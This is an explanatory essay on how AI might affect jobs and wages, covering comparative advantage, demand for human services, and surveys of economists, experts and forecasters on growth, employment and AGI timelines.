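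Korinek and Suh object that new jobs only recombine old abilities. Writing prompts for an AI, for example, requires deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging whether to try again, all of which people could do long before chatbots. A machine with every basic human ability could therefore do any new job as soon as somebody invented it. Autor and Thompson disagree, because new occupations involve expertise that nobody had before. They are probably right about the past, but a machine that could do every job as well as a person would also have to be able to learn new expertise, so their argument holds only while no such machine exists. Autor and Thompson themselves describe a scenario in which human labour loses all its scarcity value. They are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain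 about 2040 and 2050.

### Comparative advantage

Simon's argument from comparative advantage applies even if machines are better than people at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft ten contracts or answer 40 customer calls, and a person can draft one contract or answer eight calls. An hour of her work saves the AI a fifth of an hour if she answers calls, but only a tenth if she drafts a contract. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the extreme case, in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Trade between AI and people could still be worthwhile then, because the AI's time has other uses.

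In the same example, the person's hour of work is worth $2 if an hour of the AI costs $10, and 20 cents if the AI's price falls to $1. Under human-level labour replacement, comparative advantage still implies that there is always some wage at which she is worth hiring, but she may not be able to live on it, particularly if rent and food don't get cheaper along with computing.

It also does not reserve any essential task for people. Restrepo points out that if only people answered the calls, the number of calls answered would stay fixed while everything else in the economy grew. Answered calls would become so valuable that firms would use AI to answer them too, and the AI's cost would again limit the wage. Simon could assume that computers were scarce, but companies are now trying to end that scarcity by building data centres.

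### Work that people want other people to do

Some customers care whether a person does the work. Korinek and Suh call jobs that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and mention priests and judges. Trammell and Korinek report that Korinek has also suggested childcare, sport, the arts and human oversight of AI. This reason for employing people survives human-level labour replacement, almost by definition. If part of what the customer wants is a person, a machine can't do the job equally well, even if it can do everything the person does.

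Restrepo thinks enough computing could overcome most such preferences. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents presumably wouldn't. The freelance clients who stopped buying small writing jobs evidently didn't mind that no person had written the text. But better machines don't always remove the demand for people. Chess computers have been far stronger than any human for decades, and fans still watch human champions.

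How well this would support wages depends on how much of their income people spend on human work. Workers now receive about two-thirds of output. If output grew tenfold and people spent a tenth of it on one another's services, workers' total earnings would be 1.5 times what they are now. If output grew only fivefold, their earnings would fall by a quarter. Most buyers would be machine owners, who would have to keep paying more for the same hours of human time as they got richer. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses never fell close to zero after cars replaced them, but they don't think economic theory can predict what people will pay for old-fashioned services.

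## What groups of forecasters expect

Economic models show how wages would change if machines could do a given share of all tasks, but not how likely that is or when it might happen. Several organisations have asked economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters for dates and figures. Most of these groups expect AI to become much more capable within a few years, but they forecast far less dramatic changes in the economy. A small change in a question can shift their predicted dates by decades.

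### Three scenarios for 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. Most results combine the company employees and policy researchers as "AI experts".

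Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and estimated the chance that each would best match reality.

| Scenario | Programming | Physical work | Research | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unloading dishwashers in some homes | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | 38.6% |
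| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Doing dishes as fast as people; driving anywhere people can | Automated laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | 47.4% |
| Rapid | Better than every freelance programmer | Helping in any home or factory | Years of research done in months or days | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone had adopted it, so the scenarios describe the automation ceiling. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 percent. AI experts put it at 62 percent, the public at 59 percent and superforecasters at 55 percent, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper. All four groups thought rapid progress was the least likely of the three scenarios.

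Karger and colleagues also asked for average GDP growth in two five-year periods, and for the *labour force participation rate* at the start of 2030 and 2050. This is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, and it was 62.6 percent in January 2025. Respondents gave one forecast that took everything into account and another for each scenario. These are the medians:

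| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.1% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | About 59% | 60.0% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
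| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 4.2 percentage points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. In today's adult population of about 270 million, that is 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million lost jobs. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI overtakes people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median respondent in every group expects more than half of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. Economists expect unemployment of only 6 percent in that scenario.

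### Why they expect only 2.5 percent growth

Timing is part of the explanation. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, while the earlier growth forecast is an average for 2025 to 2029. Even in the rapid scenario, most of those years would be over before the most capable systems existed.

Economists' overall growth forecast is also consistent with their forecasts for each scenario. Their median forecasts for 2025–29 are 2.0 percent growth in the slow scenario, 2.6 percent in the moderate and 3.3 percent in the rapid. The average, weighted by the probabilities they gave the scenarios, is 2.5 percent. It is unclear why they don't expect fast growth in any of the scenarios.

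A forecast of 2.5 percent growth is higher than most. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared with theirs put growth for 2025–29 at around 2 percent, and the two that reach the late 2040s put it at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. A drop in labor force participation from 62.6 to 58.3 percent over 25 years also hides some of the productivity gain by taking nearly 0.3 percentage points off annual growth. The median economist expects total factor productivity growth to rise from about 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent by 2050, an acceleration about as large as the one economists credit to computers in the late 1990s.

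In their written answers, economists most often attributed the modest figures to slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. The median economist expects Americans to use generative AI in 10 percent of their working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024. The median forecast for 2050 is 40 percent, or 62 percent if AI progress is rapid.

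These reasons are convincing for 2030 but much less so for 2050. By then, the machines of the rapid scenario would have been on sale for two decades, and better ones would presumably have replaced them. In the 100-task model with plenty of machines, growth of 3.5 percent means the number of tasks left to people halves only about every 40 years, which is very slow if AI can already do most tasks as cheaply and reliably as a person. Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to historical figures because the survey displayed those figures prominently.

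There is also a lot of uncertainty around these medians. If progress is rapid, the median economist thinks growth in the late 2040s could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 percent. Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' answers for that scenario and found about a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050. Multiplying that by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about a 2 percent chance that both happen.

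### What the economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different progress in AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For labor force participation in 2050, about 40 percent of the variation came from disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI progress, and only 0.2 percent came from disagreement about how likely rapid progress was. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

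This result probably overstates the difference. The scenarios stop in 2030, so two economists who agree about AI in 2030 but expect very different AI in 2050 count as disagreeing about economics. Karger and colleagues also merged the slow and moderate scenarios, so their calculation leaves out any disagreement about which of the two is more likely. But the forecasts for 2030, which are little affected by the scenarios' end date, show a similar pattern, with figures for participation of 11.6 percent and 0.2 percent. Better forecasts of AI alone therefore seem unlikely to bring economists to agree about jobs.

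### When experts expect AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. It reported the answers from April and May 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Panellists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and then the year in which they would expect this if it happened. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that

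- outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2100. If it does, they expect it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047. Because these dates assume that AGI arrives, the experts' figures imply about a 40 percent chance by 2050, reaching 50 percent only in the late 2050s. That date is much later than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect, but earlier than Hanson's estimate of 60 to 90 years.

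This AGI would not amount to human-level labour replacement, because it need not do physical work and could cost five times as much as a person. But the definition is stricter in another way, because AGI would not arrive while the best people still beat AI in even one occupation. A panellist could therefore expect AI to do most office work in the 2030s and still give 2050 as the date for AGI.

The panel also rated how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35 percent chance to level 8 (which includes electricity), 24 percent to level 9 (agriculture), 11 percent to level 10 (the rise of humans), and the remaining 30 percent or so to level 7 (credit cards) or below. Among experts who answered twice, the average rating rose by 0.2 levels in nine months. Among superforecasters, it rose by 0.4.

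### Jobs in 2035

Metaculus, the forecasting site that hosted the question on Hanson's bet, collects forecasts of American employment in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*. They put total employment 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), published in August, shows employment growing 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. The two forecasts for 2035 differ by almost 13 million jobs.

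The two are not really rival forecasts, because the Bureau describes its figures as what would happen under certain assumptions, including full employment in 2035 and technological progress in line with history. If AI raised productivity equally in every industry, the Bureau's method would show higher output and the same number of jobs. The Bureau says its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

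Metaculus treats the Bureau's figure as a rough guide to a world with little AI, and attributes most of the gap to AI. This is plausible because its professional forecasters mostly give AI as their reason. But the Bureau assumes full employment, which also rules out a recession in 2035 or a labour market that is weak for other reasons. Metaculus has run a better test by asking its forecasters what they would expect if AI stopped improving, but the hub does not yet show that comparison.

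Its forecasters expect a larger effect than the economists in Karger's survey do. The forecasters' figure for 2035 is about 7 percent below the Bureau's. A straight line between the economists' participation forecasts for 2030 and 2050 puts participation in 2035 about 3 percent below the Congressional Budget Office's projection.

Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that, at the hub's launch, forecasters expected the most exposed occupations to shrink 17.2 percent by 2035 and the least exposed to grow 4.6 percent. They also expected unemployment among new graduates to double from 6 to 12 percent. Ľuboš Saloky, a professional forecaster, expected total employment to fall about 11 percent once people who had given up looking for work were included. Patrick Molgaard, another professional forecaster, expected displacement to take longer, noting that the number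 of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half even after their work was effectively obsolete.

Few people made these forecasts. The median question had 27 active forecasters in October 2026, according to the Metaculus statistics page. The forecasts also change quickly. At launch, forecasters expected employment to fall 3 percent by 2035 and the working week to shorten by four hours. They now expect employment to fall 4 percent and the working week to shorten by less than two hours.

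### One survey, two dates

AI Impacts, the research group that interviewed Hanson, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Its best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." AI Impacts asked researchers to consider what is feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore jobs such as jury service in which being human is itself an advantage.

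Other researchers in the same surveys answered a question about the full automation of labour. AI Impacts defines this as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The dates for a 50 percent chance are very different:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Years to wait, tasks | Years to wait, occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
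| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 37 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24 | 93 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18 | 74 |

The latest answers date from December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish them until September 2026, as the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

The two dates can't both be right, because occupations consist of tasks. Machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation, so the date for full automation should be no later than the date for all tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both definitions concern what machines could do. Different kinds of respondents can't explain it either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random.

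The most likely cause of the gap is what people had in mind when they answered. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers gave dates for particular ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job probably made the automation of "all occupations" seem far off. "Every task" is more abstract, and may have reminded AI researchers of the short, well-defined tests on which machines improve quickly. People answering the task question were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks the definitions and wording contribute.

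In all three surveys, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the expected wait about four times as long, even as both dates moved much closer. Hanson would presumably prefer the occupation date, because it comes from people who had thought about specific jobs. That is reasonable, but thinking about the hardest case can also make people too pessimistic. Quoting only 2042 or only 2098 gives a misleading impression of what AI researchers believe.

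### How far to trust the answers

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not respond. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues, and 10 percent replied. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. Researchers at these companies may well expect earlier dates than university researchers. In Karger and colleagues' survey, only about 3 percent of the invited experts finished, probably because it took eight hours on average. The economists who finished were younger and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and region but couldn't adjust for interest in AI.

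The AI Impacts date for every task has also moved earlier in each survey since 2016, when it was 2061. Forecasts that take full account of the evidence should move later about as often as earlier. Three revisions in the same direction could be chance, but the 12-year shift between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT reached the public, suggests that many researchers had not expected such systems.

Short-term forecasts are easier to check. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in spring 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Even at METR's slowest doubling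 time, going from the Mythos figure to eight hours would take about nine months, so the experts' date looks much too late.

Unlike groups that underestimated benchmarks, the forecasters in a 2025 exercise were about right on them but too low on AI companies' revenue, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her own 2025 forecasts had been too optimistic about almost every benchmark. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $17 billion in combined annualized revenue, but they reached $30.5 billion. She suspects that the survey gave her too low a starting point. She forecast $110 billion for December 2026. If press reports are right, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had passed that by September.

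Errors about revenue may matter more here than errors about benchmarks, because revenue more closely reflects what AI does in the economy. The revenue errors are a reason to suspect that the economists' growth forecasts are too low, but a weak one, because AI revenue can grow several-fold and still be a small part of GDP.

Long-range forecasts have almost no track record, with the exception of a 1972 survey of computer scientists. Some respondents wrongly expected human-level machines within 20 years, while others correctly thought they were more than 50 years away. This is some reason to discount early dates, but the sample was small and the technology was very different. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did well in projecting threatened occupations from 2008 to 2018, but its assumption of ordinary technological progress held during that decade.

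### Which of the four views they support

The median economist is closest to the view that AI will matter about as much as software. That economist expects faster TFP growth, on the scale of the 1990s, and 58 percent of adults in the labour force in 2050, which is roughly what the view implies. The Metaculus forecasters are also close to this view, since they expect employment to fall by only 4 percent, but they expect more disruption than software caused.

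In most of the groups, only a minority expect this boom to continue until machines replace human labour. Economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, which is a fair measure of how likely they think the necessary capabilities are by 2030. Even if progress is rapid, few of them expect the economic results that Kokotajlo and Lifland do. The clearest support for this view comes from the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Their median date for AI better than people at every mental task was 2030, though people who enter such an exercise may be unusually likely to expect fast progress.

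Nobody asked these groups directly about a bust. The closest forecast is the expert panel's 30 percent chance that AI will matter less than electricity by 2040. That figure includes cases where AI does about as much as software, so the panel's probability for Hanson's view must be lower.

Most of the dates are compatible with both a continuing boom and a further breakthrough, because respondents said when they expected a result, not how researchers would reach it. The news site Cybernews did ask 103 AI researchers about the route in October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of those researchers, 52.4 percent said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4 percent that present methods are enough and 26.2 percent that they might be. Yet 66 percent said that AGI, defined as a system that can do a wide range of mental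 tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, already exists or will within five years. At least 18 percent must therefore believe both that AGI requires a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within about five years.
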